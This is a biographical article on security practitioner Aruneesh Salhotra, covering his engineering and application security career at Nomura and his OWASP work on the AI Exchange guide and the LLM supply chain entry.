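# Aruneesh Salhotra: career in application security and work at OWASP

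## Background and engineering career, 1999 to 2015

Aruneesh Salhotra is a security practitioner in New York City who has leadership roles in several projects of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose volunteers publish free guidance and tools for securing software. Most of these projects concern the security of artificial intelligence. He joined them in 2024, after about sixteen years as a software and infrastructure engineer and nine at the bank Nomura, where he became global head of application security. He also runs a consultancy, SNM Consulting. SC Media's *Aruneesh Salhotra*, a short first-person biography, lists the OWASP roles and the consultancy. The Tech Trek, a podcast that interviewed him, gives the Nomura title.

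OWASP started in December 2001 and became an American non-profit corporation in 2004. It reports more than 275 active projects and over 250 local chapters, and both projects and chapters have "leaders". Under OWASP's *Project Policy* (2021), a project produces a tool, code or documentation and should aim for at least one release a year. Two to five leaders run each project. They must be OWASP members, they hold the post personally and not on behalf of an employer, and they have no power to sign contracts. The policy also advises them to keep to a small number of projects, since "spreading yourself too thin will likely lead to project failure". Salhotra's biography at SC Media lists leadership roles in five OWASP initiatives.

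None of the posts on Salhotra's list is with a chapter, an OWASP group that meets in one city. OWASP's *Chapters Policy* (2021) normally requires chapter leaders to live within 80 kilometres of their chapter, limits them to one chapter each, and calls for three activities a year, such as talks or training days. Chapter leaders find speakers and rooms, while project leaders are responsible for a document or program that other people download.

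Application security, the field in OWASP's name, means finding, fixing and preventing weaknesses in software itself, rather than in the networks and devices around it. In SQL injection, for example, a web page passes whatever a visitor types straight to its database, so a visitor can type a database command where the page expects a name. NIST, the American standards agency, describes DevOps as a set of processes and tools that bring together the people who write software and the people who run it, with much of the path from code to release automated. DevSecOps builds security checks into that path from the beginning. A scanner examines the code while the developer is still working on it, and the security team gets involved before the program is finished.

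ENISA's *European Cybersecurity Skills Framework (ECSF)*, a catalogue of job profiles from the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes the chief information security officer (CISO) as the person who manages an organisation's security strategy and its implementation. TechTarget's *What is a CISO (chief information security officer)?* places the job among the senior executives, often reporting to the chief information officer or directly to the board. Salhotra now uses the title at his own firm, but he worked far below that level for the first half of his career.

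### Training and posts

The main source for the years before 2015 is Stackforce's *Aruneesh Salhotra*, a page on a recruitment site that appears to reproduce his own career profile. It mistakenly gives "Jobs Remote" as the university for his mathematics degree, and it lists the skills "Trade Reporting" and "Order Management System" under a tutoring company, though they plainly belong to one of his jobs in finance. The notes to his episode of The Tech Trek support three of the employers with a tagline in his own voice, "Ex-Oracle | Ex-Liquidnet / Ex-Nortel". But both sources lead back to Salhotra, and neither is an employer's record. His biographies at SC Media and on Sessionize's *Aruneesh Salhotra*, a speaker profile, omit the early employers.

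According to Stackforce, he took a bachelor's degree in mathematics between 1993 and 1996 and then a master's in computer applications at Delhi University, which he finished in 1999. The page lists these posts up to the summer of 2015:

| Dates | Employer and place | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jul 1999 | DCM Datasystems, Delhi area | Senior software engineer |
| Jul 1999–Jan 2001 | Nortel Networks, New Delhi | Senior software engineer |
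| Jan 2001–Dec 2002 | Ciena, Boston area | Senior software engineer |
| Jan 2002–Jan 2004 | Softtech Source | Senior consultant |
| Jan 2003–Jan 2004 | Lucent | Senior software engineer |
| Sep 2004–May 2005 | FatWire (later Oracle), Mineola, New York | DevOps lead, system test lead |
| May 2005–Mar 2007 | Miletus Trading, New York | DevOps engineer, head of trade reporting settlement, head of infrastructure |
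| Mar 2007–Mar 2015 | Liquidnet, New York | DevSecOps architect, technical program manager |
| Sep 2011–Aug 2012 | Tutoring start-up, remote | Co-founder |
| Mar–Jul 2015 | Credit Suisse, New York | Senior DevOps engineer (consultant) |

Nortel, Ciena and Lucent all made equipment for telephone and data networks, so he spent most of his first five years in telecommunications. According to the Lucent entry, he built the core framework for network configuration management, the software an operator uses to set and track the settings of many network devices from one place. At Softtech Source he did development, release management and technical sales for clients that included Sony. The other early entries give only job titles. The titles call for some caution, because he is listed as a "senior" engineer from his first job, which starts in the month his master's degree ends.

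The listed dates put him at both Ciena and Softtech Source for all of 2002, and at both Softtech Source and Lucent for all of 2003. The site may print "January" wherever a profile gives only a year, as every education entry has January dates, including a certificate that begins and ends in January 2010. If so, he may have started at Softtech late in 2002, and the overlap with Ciena could be only weeks. The overlap with Lucent is harder to explain this way. Softtech, a consultancy, could have placed him at Lucent for the year, but its entry does not list Lucent among its clients. No post is listed from January to September 2004.

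The gap ends at FatWire, which sold software for managing the content of large websites. Salhotra led system testing there, which means testing the whole product as a customer would run it before it ships. Oracle bought FatWire in 2011, six years after he left, so "Ex-Oracle" in his tagline refers to his employer's later owner.

Salhotra moved into finance in May 2005, when he joined Miletus Trading, a New York brokerage. He headed the firm's infrastructure and the systems that reported completed trades and made sure the shares and money changed hands. Stackforce labels Miletus "now Liquidnet" and shows one job ending and the other beginning in March 2007, so he probably moved with the business. Liquidnet runs an electronic market in which large investors trade big blocks of shares without showing their orders to everyone else. He stayed at Liquidnet for eight years, his longest time in any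 post before Nomura. In 2010 he earned two management credentials, one for project managers and one for the people who decide what a software team builds next.

During the Liquidnet years he also co-founded a company that matched schoolchildren with tutors for one-to-one lessons in person and online. According to the profile, it served more than 600 students around New York and was sold successfully. The profile's dates conflict. The heading lists his time there as September 2011 to August 2012 and the sale as 2012, while the description below it gives a launch in 2010 and a sale in 2011. The entry doesn't name the company, so his own account is the only source for the student count and the sale.

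Salhotra spent four months at Credit Suisse as a consultant. This overlapped with his work at SNM Consulting, which he dates from April 2015, but the overlap is unremarkable because contractors often bill through their own companies. He moved to Nomura in July 2015.

The first of Salhotra's job titles to mention security is "DevSecOps architect", at Liquidnet. The title is poor evidence that he was doing security work in 2007, because "DevOps" only came into use in 2009 and "DevSecOps" later still. His 2004 title, "DevOps lead", was almost certainly something else at the time. The Liquidnet title either dates from the end of his eight years there or is a later description of the whole period, and the entry lists no duties that would show which. His remarks in conversation about those years are more informative than the titles, and they suggest that he came to security as a by-product of running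 other people's systems.

### Three stories from engineering work

In 2023 Salhotra gave an interview to Code to Cloud, a podcast sponsored by the cloud-security company Lacework and hosted by Lacework's Andy Schneider. The episode's page, Code to Cloud's *Views from a Fractional CISO delivering complete security*, has a summary, a few quotations and time stamps. The full transcript is on a copy of the sponsor's website, under the title of another guest's episode, Code to Cloud's *When Cybersecurity Means Business*. Some of its speaker labels are wrong. For instance, an answer about developers and security work is labeled as Schneider's but is evidently Salhotra's. The three stories below are labeled correctly, though, and the time stamps on the episode's page put the same subjects at about the same minutes. Salhotra does not name the employers in any of them, and he says of one that even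 giving the year would let listeners work out the company.

Salhotra told Code to Cloud about a source code leak at his employer "many, many years ago", before companies had products that gather logs from every system and flag odd behaviour. The company kept its code in CVS and Subversion, older version-control systems in which a central server holds every version of every file and developers "check out" copies to work on. Salhotra had a hunch about one person, so he went through the basic logs by hand and found far too many checkouts in a short time. He concluded that code was leaving the company and raised it. By his account, the company got the code back.

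The method makes sense because a programmer usually checks out only the part he needs and updates it in small steps, whereas someone who means to take the code copies a lot of it at once. But a burst of checkouts can also come from a new computer or an automated build, so he relied a good deal on his hunch to decide whose activity to look at and how to interpret it. He does not explain how the company recovered the code, and it is hard to be sure that no other copies remained, since code can be copied in seconds.

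Schneider had asked him how to protect source code, and his advice only partly fits the story that precedes it. Code to Cloud quotes his line that source code is "your crown jewel" and his warning about "internal actors acting against your firm". He recommends locking the main branch, the version from which a company builds its product, so that nobody can change it without review. He would also give testers read-only access to code, have someone on the company's own team approve whatever outside contractors submit, and monitor what those contractors do. Locks and reviews stop bad changes but don't prevent someone with permission to read the code from stealing it. Only his remaining measures, narrow access and attention to the logs, address that risk.

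The next story dates from about 2012, "almost 11 years" before the interview by Salhotra's account. He was leading the worldwide introduction of a batch-automation product from the vendor BMC. (The transcript has "BMC Controller", most likely a mishearing of Control-M, BMC's job scheduler.) Such a product runs routine jobs across a company's computers. Staff define a job centrally, such as a nightly command that lists log files, and a small program on each machine, called the agent, runs it. Salhotra says he has a habit of asking "how do I break stuff", and he looked for ways this arrangement could hurt the company.

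He found one in the privileges of the agents, which ran as root, the Unix account that can do anything on a machine. Anyone allowed to edit a job, even without administrator rights, could therefore replace the harmless listing command with one that deletes every file on the disk, and the agent would run it. Because every server had an agent, one altered line could take down the whole infrastructure. Salhotra told BMC that running the agent as root was probably the wrong approach. He says that the agents "used to" run that way, which implies that BMC changed it at some point, but he does not claim that his warning was the reason.

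The flaw is a common one in which a program has more privileges than its task needs, and anyone who can give it instructions can use them. Salhotra found it while installing the product, not auditing it, and raised it with the vendor, who could fix it for other customers too.

The last story is about the work he says he is proud of. At an employer he describes only as a previous organisation, and not a small one, he recorded the network connections between machines in the production environment (the systems that run the company's live business) and stored them in a database. He then separated intermittent connections from persistent ones. When a team planned maintenance on a machine, or when one failed, the database could show which other systems depended on it and who the outage would affect.

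He and his colleagues found a security use for it only afterwards. The recorded connections gave them a baseline of normal traffic, so they could compare the firewall's rules with it, allowing the connections on the list and blocking everything else. Salhotra likens this to micro-segmentation, which vendors were selling by 2023. In micro-segmentation, a company divides its network into small zones and permits only approved traffic between them, so that an intruder on one machine cannot easily reach the next. The comparison is fair as far as the data goes, but a known weakness of such a baseline is that it records what the network does, which is not always what it should do. An intruder's connection already present during the recording would pass as normal, and a legitimate job that runs once a year might be missing and get blocked. He does not say how his team dealt with either case.

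In this project, Salhotra built a partial inventory of a company's systems to find out what would break when a server went down. Years later, in 2023, he named an accurate inventory as the tool he could not do without. The first quotation from him in Code to Cloud is "You can only protect what you know about," an idea he was by then applying to cloud services and forgotten websites.

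## Application security at Nomura and work as a part-time security chief, 2015 to 2025

Nomura is a Japanese investment bank that had more than 28,000 employees in 2018, about 1,000 of them developers and engineers. Those figures come from Nick Wadge (2018), in *Securing Open Source in Nomura's Software Supply Chain*, a conference talk he gave as the bank's technology chief for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Salhotra worked at the bank for a little over ten years. Stackforce lists five posts:

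| Dates | Title |
|---|---|
| Jul 2015–Oct 2018 | Program manager, DevSecOps engineer |
| Nov 2018–Sep 2019 | DevSecOps engineer and transformation coach |
| Oct 2019–May 2021 | Technical program manager, DevSecOps and Office of the CTO |
| May 2021–Aug 2024 | Global head of application security |
| Sep 2024–Nov 2025 | US lead for third-party cyber risk management |

Judging by his job titles, he spent almost six years on how the bank built and released its software before he took charge of application security. His own profile lists no duties for any of the five posts, and only the title of global head has support from another source. His last post concerned suppliers. People in that field check whether an attacker could get in through a company that holds the bank's data or connects to its network.

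The best-documented part of his time at Nomura is a programme that scanned the bank's software for flaws in open-source code.

### Scanning open-source code

Salhotra did not start the programme. By Wadge's account, it began in about 2016, when he heard the bank's developers talking about Node, a system for running JavaScript programs, and tried it on a small computer at home. One install command downloaded hundreds of components, possibly thousands, and he had no way of knowing whether they were safe, so he switched the machine off for good. He then worked with the software company Sonatype to assess Nomura's risk, and took a one-page business case to his chief information officer. At an internal technology fair in 2017, Sonatype scanned developers' code on the spot to show them what to expect. Wadge does not mention Salhotra, who was then in the first of his five posts.

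The technique, software composition analysis (SCA), uses a scanner to list the third-party libraries in a program and look up each one's known flaws and licence. Salhotra's examples of what can go wrong include Equifax, the credit bureau that attackers broke into in 2017 through a known flaw in an open-source library, and Linksys, whose routers contained code under a licence that required the company to publish its source code.

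He describes the programme in the outlines of two conference talks, *Implementing App Security Program with emphasis on SCA* and *Breaking the Silos in order to making App Security Program Sold across Organization*. Both refer to the breach at the software-testing company Codecov, which became public in April 2021, so he wrote them around the time he became global head or later. The outlines are lists of headings with little argument, but they are specific enough to show how the programme worked.

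It began with a mandate that every application in the bank go through Nexus IQ, Sonatype's scanner. Salhotra lists support from the top and "actionable metrics" among the things this required. The scanner then applied policies, which are rules such as "no component with a critical flaw". Nomura set policies for the whole bank, for individual organisations within it and for individual applications. Salhotra calls writing the bank-wide rules "an art", since one rule has to suit very different programs. He wanted several teams to review them and a controlled process for changing them. Legal, risk and control, IT security and IT management all had a part, because a small change to a bank-wide rule could stop releases in departments that did not know about it.

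The next piece was a link to the bank's configuration management database (CMDB), its central register of systems. Salhotra lists this under audit. A scanner reports only on the programs that someone has submitted to it. An auditor will also want to know about the others, which the bank can find only by comparing the scanner's list with a full register.

Some teams could not comply at once, so the programme granted temporary waivers. Salhotra distinguishes a waiver for a quarantined component from a waiver for an application. Sonatype's "firewall" product quarantines suspect components before they reach the bank's own store of libraries. A waiver for a quarantined component releases it to any team that uses the store, while an application waiver lets a single application keep a component that breaks the rules. Edwin Kwan's team in Sydney also built automated, time-based waivers around the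 same scanner, which he describes in *Keeping up with Security*.

A waiver's expiry date makes someone look at the flaw again but doesn't repair it. Salhotra writes that developers were happy with the "lean waiver process", and he ends his outline by asking "But what next". If the waiver expires before the flaw is repaired, the bank must either block the release or renew the waiver, and renewal is tempting when developers like the process for its speed.

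He also argued against a "big bang", an attempt to fix everything at once. Salhotra recommended "baby steps", with the flaws fixed in order of priority, and discussed "grandfathering" old flaws, in which the bank exempts those that were there before a rule and enforces the rule on new code. This is practical because the first scan of a large bank's software turns up an enormous backlog, and if every old flaw blocked a release, many teams could not ship anything, including security fixes. But an attacker can use an old flaw as easily as a new one, so Salhotra wanted the bank to track the exempted flaws as technical debt, work that a team has put off and will have to do later.

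It is less certain how much of this was in place. Both outlines open with a disclaimer that they reflect "the intended security posture" and that full compliance with Nexus IQ "is WIP", or work in progress. *Nomura Transforms Software Supply Chain with 630% Scanning Increase*, an undated customer story from the vendor, Sonatype, reports that scans covered 91% of 6,352 applications and that the scanning rate had risen by 630% between two six-month periods. Such a steep rise suggests that scanning remained patchy for some time after the mandate. In October 2025 Sonatype (2025) gave Nomura an award for its software supply chain work. Salhotra had left application security more than a year earlier, and neither the customer story nor the award announcement names him. He helped to run and explain a programme that others began and continued, and these accounts do not separate his share of the results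 from theirs.

### Inventory, developers and priorities

In the 2023 Code to Cloud interview, Schneider asked Salhotra what security leaders were missing, and he answered that they lacked a complete inventory. Ten years earlier, he said, most systems sat behind a firewall and a company exposed only a few services and websites. He said that with cloud services, a company could now expose something without knowing it, such as an application on traders' desktops that becomes reachable from outside.

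He thinks the inventory should connect each server to the application that runs on it and to that application's source code. It should also name a business owner, an application owner, a support owner and someone to call if they don't respond. Applications change weekly and disappear when a company leaves a line of business, so a company with hundreds of them needs automation to keep the inventory accurate. He concedes that building this automation can be a huge undertaking for a small firm.

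He discussed the same problem from the outside with The Tech Trek. The conversation covered attack surface management, which means continually looking for everything a company exposes to the internet, and the added risk of "shadow IT", the systems that staff set up without telling the IT department. An internal register is most likely to miss these systems, so the two methods complement each other.

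Schneider also asked whether security staff should learn to program or developers should learn security. Salhotra wanted a balance but leaned toward developers doing more, because they far outnumber security specialists. He told Code to Cloud that a company may have one specialist for every 50, 200 or even 2,000 developers. He would recruit "security champions" from the development and operations teams, and give all developers tools that flag weaknesses as they write code. He compared this to quality assurance some fifteen years earlier, when companies brought in tools that helped developers make their code faster and less prone to crashes.

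The comparison is only partly accurate, because users complain about crashes, while a security hole can go unnoticed for years, so developers get much less feedback on it. Salhotra's remedy is to put a dollar figure on breaches. He also accepts that a company with old software cannot fix all of it, and suggests compensating controls, such as micro-segmentation, to contain an intruder who gets in through the old software.

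Salhotra's third theme, ranking, follows from the shortage of people. A company with 10,000 open findings has to choose which to fix first, and at the end of the interview he brought up "risk-based prioritization" as a subject they had missed. He would consider what the affected system does for the business and what attackers are doing now, and he named two public sources for the latter. Cloud Security Alliance's *3 Critical Steps for Application Security Teams in 2024* explains both. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), which the American government maintains, lists flaws that attackers have already used. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses machine learning to predict whether attackers will use a particular flaw. According to Sonatype, Nomura's release checks later used the KEV catalogue too, along with combined risk scores. The list of Salhotra's publications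 on the website AI Cloud Governance includes an article that, judging by its title, draws lessons from the NFL, the American professional football league, for ranking software flaws by risk.

### The flaw that the program never reaches

His main example of ranking by real exposure comes from SCA. A scanner flags a library because one of its functions has a flaw, but the program may use the library without ever calling that function. Salhotra asked on Code to Cloud why the library should be blocked at all in that case.

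Suppose a company's website uses an image library with two functions. One resizes pictures, and the other reads an obsolete file format and has a serious flaw. The website only resizes pictures. An ordinary SCA tool reads the manifest, the file in which developers list the libraries they use, finds the library's name and version in a database of flaws, and reports the flaw. A tool with reachability analysis also builds a call graph, a map of which function calls which, and follows every call from the points where the program can start running. If no path leads to the format reader, the tool marks the flaw as unreachable, and the team can work on something else first.

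That conclusion could be wrong if the map is missing calls. The resizing function might call the format reader whenever someone uploads a picture in the old format. The tool can detect this only if it follows calls inside the library, and *How to Use Reachability Analysis to Prioritize SCA Findings*, a guide from the vendor Deepfactor, warns of gaps in the graph where the tool has not scanned a library's source. A program can also choose a function by name while it runs, for instance from a settings file, so the code contains no visible call to follow. The map may also have the opposite error and include paths through code that never runs. *The Dynamics of Software Composition Analysis* (2019) reports both kinds of error in call graphs that tools built for real projects from the code alone.

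The alternative is runtime SCA, which records the functions a program uses while it runs. This catches the call that depends on a settings file, but it "cannot see what is not exercised", as Splunk's *The Role of SCA in Software Security* puts it. If nobody uploads an old-format picture during the recording, the format reader looks unused, even though an attacker is the person most likely to upload one. Combining the methods helps. *The Dynamics of Software Composition Analysis* merged call graphs from the code with call graphs from running programs and found significantly more vulnerable methods.

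Salhotra recommends both techniques. The notes to *Aruneesh Salhotra on Why Security is Everyone's Job*, a February 2024 episode of the Future of Application Security podcast, list them as his two approaches to managing flaws. His article *Modern Approach to Software Composition Analysis*, subtitled "Call Graph and Runtime SCA", contrasts them with tools that only read manifests. The article is chapter 44 of *97 Things Every Application Security Professional Should Know*, a collection of short pieces that Reet Kaur and Yabing Wang (2024) edited for O'Reilly, though AI Cloud Governance lists the article and the book separately.

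In the interview, Salhotra goes beyond ranking flaws and suggests that a flaw in code the program never runs may need no repair. That is riskier, because a false alarm wastes some of a developer's time, while a missed path can lead to a breach. A later update may also add a call to the flawed code, so unreachability is a better reason to delay a fix than to skip it. His argument also undercuts a figure in one of his talk abstracts, which says that more than 80% of applications use open source and have at least one vulnerability "waiting to be exploited". His reasoning in the interview implies that attackers could never reach some of those flaws.

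### SNM Consulting and the fractional CISO

Salhotra also had his own firm, SNM Consulting, throughout his years at Nomura. Stackforce lists him as its chief executive, CISO and principal. The firm's listed services range from application and cloud security to data privacy and, more recently, assessments of AI systems. Podcasts introduced him by one job or the other. In February 2024, Future of Application Security presented him as chief executive and fractional CISO of SNM, although according to his profile he was also running application security at the bank at the time. The Tech Trek says he has helped numerous organisations assess their Amazon and Microsoft cloud set-ups, but does not name them.

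A fractional CISO is a security chief who works for a company part-time or for a limited engagement. Salhotra told Code to Cloud that the typical client is a small or medium-sized business that needs someone with a security background, but not full-time. He said he first examines the company's assets and how well it protects them. Then he and the client agree on a target maturity level from one to five.

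He calls five "Nirvana" and says most companies don't need it. Three is a good general aim, but the target can differ by area, so a company might settle for three in application security and two in the software that monitors its laptops for intruders. A small firm would run out of money trying to reach five everywhere, so he sets priorities here as he does when ranking flaws.

The last product is a roadmap for reaching the target over a number of quarters or years. It may call for new tools, though Salhotra says the company sometimes already owns the right ones but has configured them badly. It also has to cover the client's legal obligations. He mentions NIST's Special Publication 800-53 as a possible goal and calls it "simple", though it contains more than a thousand controls and enhancements.

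Schneider, a former CISO, asked who is held responsible for a breach, given that a permanent CISO often loses the job over one. Salhotra answered "yes and no" to whether the permanent and fractional roles differ. He told Code to Cloud that if a breach comes after the fractional CISO has delivered the assessment, one of the company's own executives is "on the chopping block", while the consultant has already left and can point to the recommendations. The consultant's reputation is still at stake, because if a breach follows a week after a cloud assessment, the company can tell others whom it hired and what that person missed.

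Under ENISA's job profile, a CISO is responsible for both writing the security strategy and carrying it out. In the engagement Salhotra describes, the consultant mostly writes the plan, and the people who stay have to carry it out and take the blame if it fails. A small company that hires a fractional CISO therefore still needs an employee with the authority and time to carry out the plan.

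## Entry into OWASP and the AI Exchange, 2024 and 2025

Salhotra took up three OWASP posts in 2024 while still working at Nomura and running SNM Consulting. According to Stackforce, he became co-lead of the AI Exchange, which publishes a free guide to AI security, in January. He became a leader of the Serverless Top Ten in May and joined the group behind the Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications in September. None of these is a chapter post, and the "NY Metro Chapter" in some of his biographies belongs to InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and private companies.

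His titles vary between biographies. They are most modest in the one OWASP published for a developer event in 2024 and most impressive in the one it published for its Vienna conference in June 2026.

| Start | Project | Title in his career profile | Titles in his biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024 | AI Exchange | Co-lead | 2024: "part of the management team" |
| May 2024 | Serverless Top Ten | Project lead | 2024: co-lead |
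| Sep 2024 | Top 10 for LLM Applications | Core member, co-author on supply chain | 2026: a leadership role; SC Media: "GenAI Lead Author" |

He may have started at the AI Exchange as one of several managers and later described himself as co-lead for the whole period. The project's website now lists him as co-lead.

In *Volunteer Work in Cybersecurity Nonprofits*, a Secure and Simple podcast interview from about August 2025, Salhotra explained how he joined the AI Exchange. In 2023 he was an ordinary user of AI tools who wanted to understand how they worked, so he started a study group of 11 or 12 people that met every two weeks. At the beginning of 2024 he saw a post about the project by its leader, Rob van der Veer. He reasoned that he would learn much faster among an "army of people" than with a handful.

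Dejan Kosutic, the host of Secure and Simple, asked Salhotra what volunteers get in return. Salhotra answered that the work had brought credibility to his name and his company. Volunteers also see drafts that may later become standards, which is useful to a consultant. He said that some of the people he had brought into OWASP wanted only to contribute, that others wanted publicity, and that he saw nothing wrong with either. He estimated that a contributor gives one to six hours a week and a project leader much more.

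### The AI Exchange and its route into standards

The AI Exchange is a guide for people who have to secure an AI system but are not specialists in AI security. It is 383 pages long, according to its home page. The guide sorts threats by how an attacker gets in. Input threats reach the model through material fed to it, such as a web page with hidden instructions for a chatbot. Development-time threats, such as tampering with the training data, come earlier. A third group covers conventional attacks on the running system, such as breaking into its server. The guide matches the threats with controls, which prevent an attack or limit its damage, and also has chapters on testing and privacy.

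Van der Veer founded the project. He is chief AI officer at the Software Improvement Group, which donated the first framework of threats and controls. According to OWASP AI Exchange's *Connect with us*, he also belongs to the working group for ISO/IEC 27090, the international standard on AI security, and is a co-editor in the European group writing a security standard for the EU's AI Act.

Most of the project's influence comes from people like him. Volunteers add to the guide or correct it in public. Members who also sit on a standards committee then propose the material there, and the committee edits it, sends it out for comment and votes. The Act sets requirements in general terms, and a standard written for it describes in detail how a company can meet them, so the standard's wording matters to companies that must comply.

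Salhotra told Secure and Simple that the EU AI Act had "adopted" the project's material, though he added that the text was still going through refinement and public comment. The material went into a draft standard for the Act, not into the Act itself. The draft was still under review a year later. The project's contributor page credits seventeen people, not including Salhotra, with reviewing it in the summer of 2026.

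The project's statement that it "shaped" the ISO standard and the European draft is plausible, since its founder helps write both. But the statement is the project's own, and it doesn't specify how much of the guide remained after the committees' editing. Some outside evidence suggests that specialists take the guide seriously. OASIS Open, a standards consortium, describes a 2025 paper on AI supply chains that looks for gaps in the AI Exchange and two other frameworks, SAIF and MITRE ATLAS.

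Kosutic asked how the guide relates to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Salhotra said he had asked almost the same thing when he joined. He explained that the guide collects threats and controls for standards writers to use, and does not compete with their standards. He also thinks governments need groups like OWASP because they lack the staff to write technical guidance, and private companies might give them biased advice.

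### Salhotra's part in the Exchange

The project's three leaders are van der Veer, Salhotra and Behnaz Karimi, a security engineer at Accenture. The contributor page of the OWASP AI Exchange credits Salhotra with "Collaboration, Sponsorship, Agentic AI, Step by Step Guide, management". Unlike van der Veer's credit, Salhotra's does not include "content". The page lists a technical subject for many of the other 80 people. For example, Niklas Bunzel of the Fraunhofer institute contributed material on attacks that trick a model with altered inputs, and Disesdi Susanna Cox wrote on testing and on federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data.

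Only two of Salhotra's credits concern the guide's subject matter, and he shares both. One is for the step-by-step guide for organisations, which he shares with Marko Lihter, who is also credited with building the website. The other is for agentic AI, or systems that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a browser or an email account. Chris Cochran led that work in 2026, and Violeta Klein made "substantial contributions". These one-line credits do not show who wrote which paragraph, but they fit Salhotra's own account. He told Secure and Simple that he started by getting the project into conferences, blogs and articles, then turned to raising money in early 2025.

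The money pays for merchandise and for travel, since some volunteers' employers won't send them to conferences. Salhotra expected to raise one and a half times his target for 2025, though he did not say what the target was. The project's website lists his OWASP address as the contact for sponsors. The OWASP AI Exchange's sponsorship page lists three sponsors: Straiker at the gold level, and Casco and AI Security Academy at silver. All three sell AI security products or training.

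Sponsors get visibility and, according to the same page, a chance to help develop guidelines, standards and regulations. This is in slight tension with Salhotra's argument that governments come to OWASP because it is neutral. The contributor page also credits an employee of Straiker with "massive editor work" on the guide. However, anyone may contribute without paying, and the project's rules bar the promotion of commercial tools and ask contributors to disclose their connections to anything they cite. Stackforce lists Salhotra as a strategic adviser to a company called AI Security Academy from January 2026, and if this is the sponsor, he advises a company whose sponsorship he handles.

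In a March 2026 email thread, *Need signing contact* (van der Veer, 2026), the project's founder asked OWASP's board, with Salhotra copied in, for someone to sign a venue contract. The project was about to bring several standards bodies together near Washington, paid for by its own sponsors. Project leaders cannot sign contracts, and it turned out that the board cannot either. The contract had been waiting for a signature for ten days, and the venue was free to give the room to someone else. A separate request about a sponsor had been open for 45 days. Steve Springett, who chaired the board, explained that OWASP had recently lost two employees. Andrew van der Stock, OWASP's executive director, then apologised to "Rob and Aruneesh" and asked for the contract again.

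This delay happened because the foundation was short of staff, van der Stock could find no signing request in his inbox, and van der Veer had not logged a ticket for the contract because he thought tickets were only for invoices. Salhotra had told Kosutic that foundations are slow "by design" because they consult everyone before they decide, but consultation played no part in this case.

The meeting went ahead on April 21. Seven organisations agreed there to coordinate their guidance on AI security under the name MOSAIC, according to the SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). They included OWASP, NIST and SANS, a security training body that co-hosted the event. They planned to start with common definitions of words such as "risk", because their meanings can differ between guides. Van der Veer credited Cox with the idea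 for the meeting. The announcement does not mention Salhotra, and the emails show only that he was one of the two project leaders OWASP's staff dealt with over the contract.

The three leaders presented the guide together at OWASP's Vienna conference that June.

### The serverless and language-model lists

OWASP's best-known publication is its Top 10, a ranking of the most serious security risks in web applications. Volunteers have since made similar lists for other technologies, and Salhotra's other two roles from 2024 are with such projects.

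In serverless computing, a company gives a cloud provider small pieces of code, called functions, and the provider runs each one only when something triggers it. The company doesn't maintain a server, but it still has to secure the code. For instance, a function that starts whenever someone uploads a file can receive a malicious command in the file's name, and that command may never pass through a firewall that inspects web traffic.

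The project was almost six years old when Salhotra joined. Its first report, from October 2018, examines how each attack in the existing Top 10 changes in a serverless system. OWASP called it a "first glance" and a baseline for an official list, which it planned to base on data from real applications and release in October 2019. Salhotra's career profile describes the project's aim of educating developers about common serverless flaws, but it does not mention a new edition or any text he wrote. He has said much less in public about this project than about the AI Exchange.

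Salhotra claims to have written a specific part of the Top 10 for LLM Applications. The list covers programs built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and its November 2024 edition ranks the supply chain third. That entry covers everything a company takes from others when it builds such a program: software libraries, data, the trained model, and adapters, which are small add-on files that adjust a model to a task.

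The subject is close to the open-source scanning he had worked on at Nomura, but a model is harder to check than a library. A trained model is a huge collection of numbers, and nobody can find hidden behaviour by reading them the way a programmer reads source code. Someone could therefore alter a popular model and publish the copy under a similar name. The entry recommends vetting suppliers, keeping an inventory of components, and using signatures and file hashes to confirm that a model is the one its publisher released. It also recommends testing models before use, because a valid signature shows only that a model has not changed since the publisher signed it, and the model may already have had a problem then.

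Stackforce gives Salhotra's role as "Co-Author for the Supply Chain", in a group of more than 400 experts. This is his own description, but it is precise and modest, and a better guide than the biographies that give him a leadership role in the whole list. The list belongs to OWASP's GenAI Security Project, and CyberRisk Alliance's *Scott Clinton* identifies Clinton as the project's co-chair. The phrase "GenAI Lead Author" in SC Media might mean that Salhotra led the writing of the supply chain entry, though "co-author" suggests that he shared it.

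Less evidence supports the claim to a leadership role in the Agentic AI Top Ten, a separate list. His career profile lists no post there. The closest thing to one is his credit for agentic AI at the AI Exchange, a different project.

### The Coalition for Secure AI

OASIS Open hosts the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that develops shared methods for building and running AI systems securely. CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* describes two bodies at the top. The governing board, on which each sponsoring company has a vote, controls the budget and approves official publications. The Technical Steering Committee is responsible for technical direction and has some appointed seats for universities, non-profits and governments.

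On March 21, 2025, CoSAI's governing board voted unanimously to offer OWASP a seat on the technical committee. Van der Veer (2025), in *CosAI welcomes OWASP!*, told OWASP's board about the vote and noted that OWASP would be the committee's first non-sponsor member. The seat would give OWASP a say in CoSAI's technical work without a sponsor's fee, but no vote of its own on the governing board.

OWASP still had to complete its own checks, and the next step was a call with CoSAI about who should represent OWASP. Van der Veer suggested that he, Salhotra and Clinton attend, and left the decision to Springett, the board's delegate on the matter. Three days later van der Stock asked for the partnership agreement so that he could proceed. Salhotra received the emails but did not write in the thread. The suggestion is evidence that van der Veer, the project's founder, counted Salhotra among the people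 who handle its outside relations, but the thread ends before anyone chooses a representative.

The OWASP Gen AI Security Project (2025) announced a panel with CoSAI and the Linux Foundation at that spring's RSA Conference, one of the security industry's largest.

### Talks on adopting AI

Salhotra's speaker profile on Sessionize has abstracts for two talks about AI. The title of one, *Practical Step-by-step Guide for Organizations to embrace AI Safely and Securely*, is close to the name of the guide that the AI Exchange credits him and Lihter for.

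The talk starts with choosing a use case. Salhotra wants an organisation to ask where AI would add the most value and how that fits its purpose before it buys anything. It should then set up a steering committee of leaders from different parts of the organisation to keep projects in line with business goals and ethical standards. It should consider legal compliance at every stage, so that lawyers see a system before it is finished. After a controlled launch, it should keep monitoring the system and recalibrate it if its performance slips or the rules change.

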